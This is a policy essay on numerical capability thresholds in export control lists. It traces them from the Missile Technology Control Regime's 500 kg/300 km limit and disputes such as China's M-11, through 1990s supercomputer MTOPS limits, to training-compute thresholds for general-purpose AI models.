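# Capability thresholds in control lists, from missiles and drones to general-purpose AI models

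## What a control list is and why it draws a line at a number

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. A control list is the official list of items that need a licence. Some are weapons. Many others, such as valves, lasers and fast computers, are dual-use, meaning that they have ordinary civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Governments don't want to license every valve, so a typical dual-use entry describes the item by measurable properties and applies only past a stated value, called the threshold. Governments have set thresholds for the range and payload of missiles, the speed of computers and, since 2023, the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

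The lists grew out of agreements among supplier states. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict trade with the communist bloc. It kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, and members could export the most sensitive items to the bloc only if every member agreed. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994 and replaced it two years later with the more permissive Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (Ford 2022, *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*). Separate groups deal with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. The chemical group dates from 1985, after Iraq had bought some ingredients for its chemical weapons through legitimate trade.

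### From the list entry to the licence

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) is a typical example. Its main dual-use section runs from category 0, nuclear materials, to category 9, aerospace, with electronics, computers and lasers in between. A code letter marks each entry that comes from an international regime. Even among weapons, the list often classifies items by number. Automatic weapons with a calibre of 12.7 mm or less fall under one heading and larger ones under the next. Handguns made before 1890 are exempt, as are those designed for tranquillising animals.

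American entries work the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, keeps the Commerce Control List. One entry, which BIS uses as an example, covers valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or more, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys of them. A 4 mm valve of identical construction falls outside the entry. A manufacturer can determine whether a valve is covered from a drawing and a materials certificate.

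The seller applies for a licence if the product is on the list and the destination requires one. Under the best-practice guidelines of the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), an application for the most sensitive goods should give the item's type, quantity, value and performance, the names of the applicant, the buyer and the end user, and the intended use. Officials then consider whether the quantity and the technical level make sense for that use. They may visit the buyer beforehand, demand a promise not to re-export, and check after delivery. For less sensitive goods, a state may issue a general licence, which allows unlimited shipments to a group of countries if the exporter keeps records.

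A threshold can determine how officials treat a license application as well as whether a seller has to make one. Officials refuse applications except in rare cases under a presumption of denial, but judge each on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter meets further conditions. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

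Some sales need a licence even though the product appears on no list. End-use controls impose this requirement based on who will use an item or for what, and those that cover unlisted items are also called catch-all controls. In a 2026 account of export controls on AI, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says these controls usually cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. National law can go further. BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule, by sending what exporters call an is-informed letter.

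End-use controls work only if the exporter or its government knows something about how the goods may be used. Under a 2003 understanding among the Wassenaar states, an unlisted item requires a licence when the authorities tell the exporter that it may be meant for a military use, and an exporter who is aware of such a use must report it. If neither knows of such a use, the exporter ships the goods without a licence. A threshold applies regardless of what anyone knows about the buyer.

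### Why regulators like numbers

Exporters classify their own products, and governments could hardly run the system otherwise. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) give companies a six-step order of review that they can complete on their own, and explain that the drafters of one key definition deliberately avoided subjective words such as "insignificant". Two honest engineers should agree on whether a part measures 5 mm, even if they may disagree about whether it is significant.

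Customs officers also need criteria they can check. The Wassenaar guidelines recommend training them to identify items of concern, which is easier when the entry gives a dimension or a material than when it gives a purpose. But officers cannot check every property by looking at a shipment. For the AI chips covered by its January 2026 rule, BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from each shipment and confirm the performance figures. The need for this testing weakens the appeal of a numerical threshold, which is that anyone can verify it.

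A number also makes a control list easier to negotiate, because delegations can compromise on a figure and revise it later without rewriting the entry. Wassenaar has 42 participating states. According to a WTO publication, they agree the lists by consensus and then apply them through their own national controls. Wassenaar's criteria for choosing dual-use items include whether states can write "a clear and objective specification" of the item, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether outsiders also sell it.

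*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that states can know whom to target, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items to be controlled. A numerical threshold helps only with the third, and only to the extent that the property it measures is linked to the harm the controls are meant to prevent.

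Suppose that 100 products each have a score on some measured property, and that 10 of them are suitable for use in a weapon. A limit at 50 covers 8 of those 10 along with 12 harmless products, while a limit at 70 covers 5 of the 10 and only 3 harmless products. If the makers of 3 of the 8 then redesign their products to score 49, the limit at 50 covers only 5 of the 10.

| Limit (invented figures) | Weapon-suited products caught, of 10 | Harmless products caught, of 90 |
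|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 12 |
| 70 | 5 | 3 |
| 50, after three redesigns | 5 | 12 |

Before the redesign, the regulator had to trade missed weapons against needless paperwork. Afterwards, the lower limit catches no more dangerous products than the higher one did, and still burdens four times as many harmless ones. Cutting the limit to 45 would recapture the three, along with any harmless product that scores between 45 and 49, but the makers could redesign again. Whether the control has failed depends on how much worse a product scoring 49 is for the weapon-builder than the one it replaced, which the table does not show. If it is much worse, the limit has done some good even though it catches fewer dangerous products.

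### Five ways round a threshold

Redesign below the threshold, as in the example, means that the seller changes a product to measure just under the limit while keeping most of its usefulness. This breaks no list-based rule, but an end-use control may still apply to the new version if someone knows where it is going.

In aggregation, a buyer combines many unmodified, uncontrolled items to do the work of one controlled item, for instance by linking a roomful of ordinary computers in place of a single restricted machine. This works for any task that can be split into parts, and an entry that measures items one at a time does not cover it.

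In substitution, the buyer uses a different item or method that the control does not cover to reach the same end. A list-maker can add the substitute, but this makes the list longer and requires a new group of lawful users to get licences.

A company can also use an item without receiving it. If it cannot import a restricted computer, it can rent time on one in another country, send in its data and get back the results. The January 2026 chip rule includes conditions meant to address this. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries or whose parent companies have their headquarters there.

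Last, the buyer may get a comparable item from a supplier outside the control. The extent to which this is possible is called foreign availability. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* set four conditions for it under American law: the foreign item must be of comparable quality, the country in question must be able to obtain it in fact, it must come from a non-US source, and there must be enough of it to make the US control ineffective. A company that has been denied a licence can submit evidence such as a foreign maker's catalogue. If the Secretary of Commerce agrees, the control lapses or the licence is granted, unless foreign-policy reasons prevent this or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the President must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The text was still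 part of American law in May 2026, but it counts Estonia and Latvia among the "controlled countries" and refers to the former CoCom, so it is a better guide to the concept than to current practice.

### Software, know-how and published information

Control lists usually tie software and technology to a listed physical item, because a computer program or production method often has no property comparable to a valve's diameter. "Technology" here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The lists use two tests to establish this link.

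The performance threshold for a product also determines which technology for making it is controlled. The test is whether the technology is "required", which BIS defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a made-up product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or beyond. Only D and E are required technology, so A, B and C are not controlled, even though nobody could build the controlled product without them.

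"Specially designed" is the other test, and it covers parts and software in particular. The American version first catches any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. It then releases screws and other fasteners, parts equivalent to those in ordinary products already in production, and items developed for general purposes with no particular product in mind. A fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft stays released if its maker reshapes it solely to fit a military aircraft, but not if its performance changes too. BIS says that a garage door opener is not specially designed to set off a charge, although its coded signal could in principle do so, because its range and coding fall short of what detonating equipment usually needs. Brockmann notes that some states apply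 the phrase more strictly than others.

Published information is mostly exempt. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them, but not if they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary. Some published encryption software remains subject to the rules, as do files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine to make a firearm frame or receiver. Governments can therefore still control published files when they consider the danger specific enough.

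### How the lists apply to AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, which requires access to the other model's outputs but not to its weights.

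Brockmann finds that trained models, and the algorithms and data behind them, could count as software or technology under existing lists, but that few meet the tests for control. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they are not "required" for any controlled item, even when the finished model is controlled. The intended use is easier to infer from training data, because people select and label it for a purpose. Many arms manufacturers collect their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the link to a weapon easier to establish. Off-the-shelf models are harder to deal with because they may end up in military systems even though their developers intended no such use. Brockmann concludes that controls could not cover all such transfers without seriously disrupting AI development and ordinary trade.

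Enforcement is also difficult. A model almost always crosses a border as a file transfer, which no customs officer sees, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics afterwards. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Under the plain wording of the American rule, open weights also appear to count as published information as long as anyone may pass them on.

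*AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) reports that the United States had until then mainly controlled the hardware that runs AI, and that its few controls on AI software applied only to niche models with closed weights. Cremean says this is because broader software controls would mostly not have worked. Brockmann is more hopeful about list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make classification easier. Such parameters could suit a system with one function to measure, but a general-purpose model has no single function, so regulators who wanted to cover such models had to find another number. From 2023, they usually chose training compute.

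## Missiles, 1987 to 2003: a limit set by range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a common export policy, not a treaty. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States announced it on 16 April 1987. Under its best-known threshold, members should almost never export a rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The members, now 35, apply a shared control list through their own laws, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

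Missile tests and attempted purchases had worried the US government. According to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a critical history from the Washington think tank CSIS, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya carried out high-profile tests between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India launched its own space rocket. In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and talks with allies followed.

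The negotiators considered binding rules and rejected them. Richard Speier, who took part for the Pentagon, explains why in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles often help a country to defend itself, and they share components with the more dangerous kinds, so officials needed discretion to judge each sale. Speier also thought a treaty would weaken restraint on missiles below its limit, because governments that sign a treaty want assurance that they may do whatever it does not prohibit.

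### Where the two numbers came from

A Pentagon working group chose the figures at a meeting on 3 June 1983. Speier describes the meeting in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), in a passage that CSIS reprints. The group based the payload on an estimate by a staff member of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory that the lightest warhead the countries of concern were likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. It based the range on Korea, the most compact region where nuclear-capable missiles seemed likely to spread. An army there would need a range of about 300 km to keep its missiles well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it.

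The group proposed a third criterion, an accuracy of 10 km, reasoning that a wider miss would significantly reduce the damage a 20-kiloton bomb did to a spread-out city. Accuracy did not become part of the main threshold, but an entry further down the control list covers guidance sets accurate to 3.33% of range or better, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km.

Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, instead says that the negotiators modelled the limit on the Scud-B, a Soviet missile with a range of 300 km that more countries had bought than any other. Speier was there and names the meeting, so his version is probably the better guide to what the officials had in mind. In either case, the limit covered the Scud. It was the only widely exported ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987, so the new rule disturbed very little existing trade in complete missiles.

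### What the two categories contain

Category I covers complete systems past both the range and payload limits, including ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, space launchers, drones and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere. It also covers their major parts, such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, large engines, guidance sets and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of all these items, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. When they do approve an export, which is rare, the buyer's government must give binding assurances and the seller's government must take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. Members never approve exports of factories for making Category I items.

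Everything else on the list is in Category II, which members review case by case. Most of the 82 pages of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) cover this category, which includes fine aluminium powder for fuel, vacuum mixers with a capacity of 110 litres or more, precision ball bearings, gyroscopes and test stands. Many of the entries have their own thresholds, and most of the items have uses outside missiles.

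The entries for parts are meant to stop a buyer from getting round the main limit by importing a missile in pieces. For example, a solid-fuel motor usable in a Category I rocket is itself in Category I if its total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds. The 1983 working group wanted to make building a missile difficult by leaving a determined country only small pieces to work from, though it did not expect to deny such a country every component.

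### Lighter weapons and the changes of 1993

The 500 kg figure made sense only for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of fissile material, which sets a minimum weight for the bomb. Chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum, as a US government guide to the list explains in its chapter on *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for various missiles.

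The members kept the payload figure and added other rules around it, because a lower figure would have covered the great many missiles and drones that can carry a light load. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) describes three changes. The members expanded the regime's stated purpose to include chemical and biological weapons. They extended the presumption of denial to any missile, on the list or not, that a government judged to be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. They also added a Category II entry for every system with a range of 300 km or more, regardless of payload. The new guidelines took effect in January 1993.

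The second change made officials' job harder. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that members had previously denied a specific capability and now had to assess a buyer's intentions, which is more subjective. In 2003 members added a catch-all control for unlisted items.

### Trading payload for range

A rocket that carries less flies further, so a range figure means little without the payload that goes with it. The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket reaches when its propellant runs out:

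v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass once the propellant is gone. On a flat, airless earth, and ignoring the speed lost to gravity during the burn, the rocket's maximum range is v²/g, where g is 9.81 m/s².

A hypothetical rocket weighs 4,000 kg at launch, with 2,081 kg of propellant, 800 kg of payload and 1,119 kg of structure and engine. Its exhaust speed is 2,256 m/s. At burnout it weighs 1,919 kg, so it reaches 2,256 × ln(4,000/1,919), or about 1,657 m/s, and flies about 280 km. Reducing the payload to 500 kg and changing nothing else raises the final speed to 1,865 m/s and the range to 354 km.

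| Payload | Launch mass | Speed at burnout | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 4,000 kg | 1,657 m/s | 280 km |
| 708 kg | 3,908 kg | 1,716 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,865 m/s | 354 km |
| 200 kg | 3,400 kg | 2,136 m/s | 465 km |

The rocket can fly more than 300 km if its owner removes about 92 kg. If regulators relied on the manufacturer's advertised range, a seller could fit a heavy warhead, advertise a range of 280 km, and leave the buyer to reduce the weight.

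Because a missile can fly further with a lighter payload, the limit applies to what American officials call inherent capability, the most the design can achieve at any combination of range and payload. Under the current MTCR annex, governments should take this trade-off into account. They calculate range with full tanks, no wind and, for rockets, the trajectory that carries them furthest, ignoring operating restrictions and the range of any data link. For drones, they count the one-way distance. A maker therefore cannot bring a missile under the limit by promising that it will be flown only over shorter distances.

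This closes a gap, but inherent capability is much harder to check than the size of a valve. An analyst has to calculate it from the missile's masses and engine performance, which the seller knows but other governments often have to estimate.

### China's M-11

The numbers in the example come from a dispute over the M-11, a missile that China built mainly for export. It had a reported range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload. Chinese officials argued that it was outside the regime because its range was less than 300 km. American officials replied that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. The simple calculation above also gives a range well over 300 km at that payload.

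China was not a member of the regime, so the United States used sanctions to press China to accept its interpretation of the rules. It imposed them in June 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan, and China promised to observe the regime's limits, orally that November and in writing the next February. Wolfsthal says that Chinese officials knew Washington took the promise to cover the M-11, even if they never said so. Late in 1992, reports emerged of a new delivery to Pakistan. *Suspected Chinese missile sale overshadows US trade visit*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, put the number of missiles at 24. An official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1993) admitted that China had supplied missiles but said they were small and not covered by the regime.

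In August 1993 the Clinton administration concluded that China had shipped M-11 equipment and technology, though not necessarily whole missiles. It barred sales of American missile technology to ten Chinese firms and to Pakistan's defence ministry, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*. The two governments reached an agreement on 4 October 1994. Washington lifted the sanctions, and China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range their makers advertised. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the commitment "not ambiguous". Wolfsthal was less sure, because no Chinese official had mentioned the M-11 by name.

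China also objected that the regime's founders had exempted manned aircraft, which can deliver a nuclear bomb too. In 1992 the United States agreed to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Wolfsthal calls the American position a double standard and thinks the M-11 shipment may have been a reply to that sale.

The 1994 deal settled the meaning of the threshold but did not end the trade. Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, two former US officials whom Spector quotes, wrote in 2002 that Chinese firms had continued to supply missile-related industrial technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. In August 2002, China published its own missile control list, which was close to the regime's.

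### Export versions just under the limit

Russia, a member since 1995, sells a version of its Iskander ballistic missile called the Iskander-E. Its makers advertise a range of 280 km and a warhead of 480 kg, just under both limits. The Russian army's own Iskander flies up to about 500 km. India and Russia similarly gave a range of 290 km and a warhead of 200 to 300 kg for the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile they developed together and first tested in 2001. India was then outside the regime, and Russia could not easily have helped it build a bigger missile. India joined in 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a range of more than 400 km.

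These redesigns stay below the threshold, but they differ from the M-11, which had payload to spare. Its owner could convert it into a Category I missile by loading it lightly. The advertised Iskander-E is under the limit on both range and payload. Adding 20 kg to its warhead would shorten its range, and flying it past 300 km would mean carrying less than 480 kg. If the published figures are accurate, no trade-off between the two puts it in Category I, although with a light load it could well pass 300 km and fall under the Category II entry of 1993. The buyer gets a modern and accurate missile that is slightly too weak for the nuclear warhead the Pentagon had in mind in 1983. The limit has worked in keeping that warhead off the missile, but it does little about conventional strikes, in which accuracy can make up for a lighter warhead.

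### Iraq's 150 km limit

The UN Security Council set a stricter threshold for Iraq in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 barred the country from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, but did not specify a payload. The limit applied to possession, not just trade, and UN inspectors could enter Iraqi factories to check compliance.

Iraq was allowed to develop missiles with a range of up to 150 km, but by its own declaration, 13 of 40 test flights of its Al Samoud II went further. Hans Blix, the head of the inspectors, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the longest had reached 183 km, 22% over the limit. Iraqi officials answered that the test missiles had flown without their guidance equipment and were lighter than the finished weapon would be. As with the M-11, the dispute was about how weight affects range, but the evidence this time was a test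 record rather than the seller's brochure.

Blix put the question to a panel of missile experts from several countries, who used design data supplied by Iraq as well as the flights. On 14 February he reported that they had unanimously concluded that both declared variants of the Al Samoud II could exceed 150 km, which made the missile illegal for Iraq. He ordered its destruction, and by 7 March Iraq had scrapped 34 of the missiles under UN supervision. The American-led invasion began on 20 March.

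The inspectors had also set a cruder limit in 1994, when they told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, since a wider body holds more propellant. Iraq nevertheless built the Al Samoud II with a diameter of 760 mm, which gives its tanks about 60% more cross-section than a 600 mm body. The inspectors therefore had an easy measurement, a test record and a full set of engineering data that all supported the same conclusion, which is much more evidence than exporting governments usually have.

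### Space launchers

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another country. The *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), which the US government produces, says that the critical differences between a space launcher and a ballistic missile are the payload and the intended use, and that a launcher can serve as a missile if it is given a weapon and different guidance algorithms. Even a launcher that can lift only a light satellite may be over the limit, because reaching orbit takes far more speed than flying 300 km. A rocket that puts less than 500 kg into orbit may be able to carry more than 500 kg over that distance.

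The founders argued over launchers for a year and a half. Some feared that a ban on peaceful rockets would reduce support for the regime. Speier writes that eventually "all seven governments yielded to the laws of physics" and gave launchers and missiles identical restrictions. He adds that a country can benefit from space without owning a rocket, because several suppliers compete to launch customers' satellites, selling the use of the technology while keeping the hardware.

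The regime made little allowance for countries that wanted their own space launchers. Its guidelines say it is not meant to impede national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, but almost any launcher programme could. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) finds no general exception for space programmes, only limited technical ones for specific items. One lets members treat small engines for moving satellites, with a thrust of up to 1 kilonewton, as Category II if the buyer signs an end-use statement. The United States loosened its own practice in January 2025 with a presidential memorandum. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, the memorandum gave agencies more room to approve exports of Category I launchers and missiles to partners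 with strong export controls, but not exports of complete factories.

Defensive missiles faced the same difficulty. CSIS reports that a strict reading of the rules once blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3, which shoots down ballistic missiles, because its booster could in principle have carried a warhead. Germany is now buying it after years of opposition from the State Department.

### What the regime stopped and what it did not

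Analysts most often cite the case of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together until they abandoned it in 1990. Spector also credits diplomacy built around the regime with helping to end two missile programmes in Brazil, a satellite launcher in Taiwan, and South Africa's missile and launcher programmes. Several Eastern European states destroyed their Scuds and similar missiles. The Arms Control Association gives much the same list and adds that the regime hampered Libya and Syria.

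India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, none of them members of the regime at the time, all expanded their missile forces. Pikayev (2001) argues that the North Korean and Iranian launches of 1998 had already shown that the controls were inadequate. Spector calls these five countries the regime's most serious setbacks, and notes that Iran and North Korea helped each other in secret, largely beyond the reach of export licensing.

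It is hard to say how much the regime contributed to these successes. Spector himself writes that outside events helped in virtually every case: new leaders, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Gulf War, and the wish of many governments to join Western institutions. Argentina and South Africa also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the regime's first decade, and a country that has given up nuclear weapons has less need for missiles to carry them. The Gulf War of 1991 cannot explain the end of the Condor II a year earlier, but the election of a new Argentine president in 1989 might. Spector seems wrong to list China's 1992 decision not to send M-11s to Pakistan as a success, because the United States found the following year that China had shipped at least some of the equipment.

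The more convincing claim is that the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to use when they had a chance to negotiate. Washington required most new members to give up Category I missiles in return for its support. It made exceptions for friendly countries. Ukraine kept its Scuds in 1998, and South Korea, which had accepted a limit of 180 km in 1979, won permission for 300 km in 2001 and 800 km in 2012. The Security Council later used the regime's list to define which missile goods nobody may send to North Korea.

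The suppliers' behaviour also provides evidence. Ford argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that members have shown much more restraint than they otherwise would have. The early record fits this. Wolfsthal could find only one glaring exception among the members by 1994, the American Trident missiles supplied to Britain, whereas China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,500 km in the late 1980s. But the founders were already reluctant to sell when they set up the regime, so the comparison probably overstates the regime's effect.

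CSIS accepts that the controls raised costs and slowed programmes while the United States and its allies dominated the technology. But it argues that they have since become self-defeating, because buyers whom Washington refused went to China or built their own industries. This criticism mostly concerns drones, for which the United States relaxed its reading of the rules in 2020 and again in 2025. The regime also restricts only what its members sell. Russia, which is still a member, now buys missiles and drones from Iran and North Korea.

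## Computers, encryption and hacking software, 1990 to 2021

The main missile limit has not changed since 1987, but the American limit on exported computers rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002 to keep pace with improvements in computers. In 2000 the United States dropped most of its limit on the strength of exported encryption. In 2013 the Wassenaar states introduced a control on hacking software that had no numerical threshold, and it applied to a large part of the computer security profession.

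### A speed limit for computers

Through the mid-1980s the United States required a licence for nearly every computer bound for a communist country. The personal computer made this impossible to enforce, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for models such as the IBM PC-XT. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to control about ten of the fastest machines by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that manufacturers resented this arrangement because its terms were secret and the decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1988 Commerce instead proposed a public threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 supercomputer.

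CoCom adopted a broader measure in June 1990, called composite theoretical performance and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processing unit the core of the formula is:

rating = R × (1/3 + w/96)

Here R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and w is the word length, the number of bits the unit handles at once. Operations on a 64-bit unit count in full, and those on a 32-bit unit count as two thirds. A machine that performs 300 million 32-bit operations a second therefore rates 200 MTOPS, just above the 195 MTOPS threshold for a supercomputer that the United States and Japan agreed on in 1991. The designers wanted a simple measure that did not depend on software and suited any type of machine. A manufacturer could calculate it from the machine's specifications.

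*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases. From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing, and a third group, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, was subject to the limits that policymakers in Washington debated. The table gives the supercomputer definition for 1991 and 1994, and the limit for civilian buyers in the third group from 1996. Until August 2000, military buyers in that group had a lower limit, initially 2,000 MTOPS.

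| Date of agreement or announcement | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1991 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

In 1991 the two governments agreed on a supercomputer threshold of 195 MTOPS. That same year, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1991 threshold.

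### When a limit is tenable

Goodman and his co-authors proposed a test for whether any such limit was worth having. There must be important military problems that only a fast computer can solve, and hostile countries with the skill to use the results, or the control has no purpose. There must also be a practical way to keep the machines out of those countries' hands, or the control will have no effect.

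They used this to define a floor and a ceiling for the control limit. The floor is the speed of the fastest machine that governments cannot control or that the target countries already have. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor that an important military use requires. A limit between the two is tenable, but no limit is tenable if the floor rises above the speed needed for every important military use.

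In mid-1995 the study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research and design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, which left a usable gap of 2,000 to 3,000 above the floor. Another group, at 10,000, included detailed weather forecasting for operations, the design of acoustic sensors and defence against anti-ship missiles. The study expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended recalculating at least once a year.

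The computing power that military work requires also changes, because better software reduces what a given problem needs and faster machines make new problems worth attempting. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. That is about a fifth of the speed that Goodman's team thought impossible to control by 1995.

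The study considered a machine's size, entry price and ease of upgrading as well as its speed, along with how many the maker sells and through whom, because all of these affect whether governments can control it. A manufacturer's engineers can keep track of a few dozen room-sized machines but not thousands of workstations sold through dealers, especially once the first owners start to replace them after about two years.

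The Clinton administration used the study to set the limits of January 1996. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS fitted the analysis, but the military limit of 2,000 was far below the floor, and officials could not explain the choice to Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticised the study for offering no measurements to show that machines at 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and for not assessing what China or Russia could do with them. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect the necessary intelligence.

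GAO's own inquiries suggested that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. But Goodman and colleagues worried mainly about American machines leaking through resellers, which a survey of foreign makers would not reveal. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) said that Goodman and colleagues had correctly forecast wide commercial sales above 2,000 MTOPS by 1997.

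The higher limits cut the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. They also left exporters to decide whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov illegally obtained 17 American computers, by GAO's count, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Chinese military research institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a dealer in Hong Kong and returned it in 1997.

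Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice of any sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. Officials had ten days to object and had to visit the machine after delivery. A visit can confirm a computer's location but not what it has been used to calculate. China allowed no visits until 1998 and controlled the timetable afterwards, and by January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding.

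### Clusters of ordinary machines

Buyers could also get around the limit by aggregation, linking ordinary computers into a cluster to work on one job. Researchers had experimented with the idea since the 1960s, and in the 1990s cheap processors and better networks made it practical for a university department.

In August 2000 the administration raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS model widely within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that people had already used off-the-shelf parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. India, one of the restricted countries, had such clusters, and one Indian facility on the American blacklist of weapons-related buyers was advertising its own design. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", and GAO called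 the whole control system ineffective.

Raising the limit could not solve this. Goodman's floor had been the speed of the best machine a buyer could get without a licence. With clusters, it became the combined speed of as many such machines as the buyer could afford and keep working together, and no limit on individual machines determines how many that is. The 1995 study considered clusters only briefly, though it warned that the controls would collapse if manufacturers moved to uncontrollable building blocks that buyers could combine.

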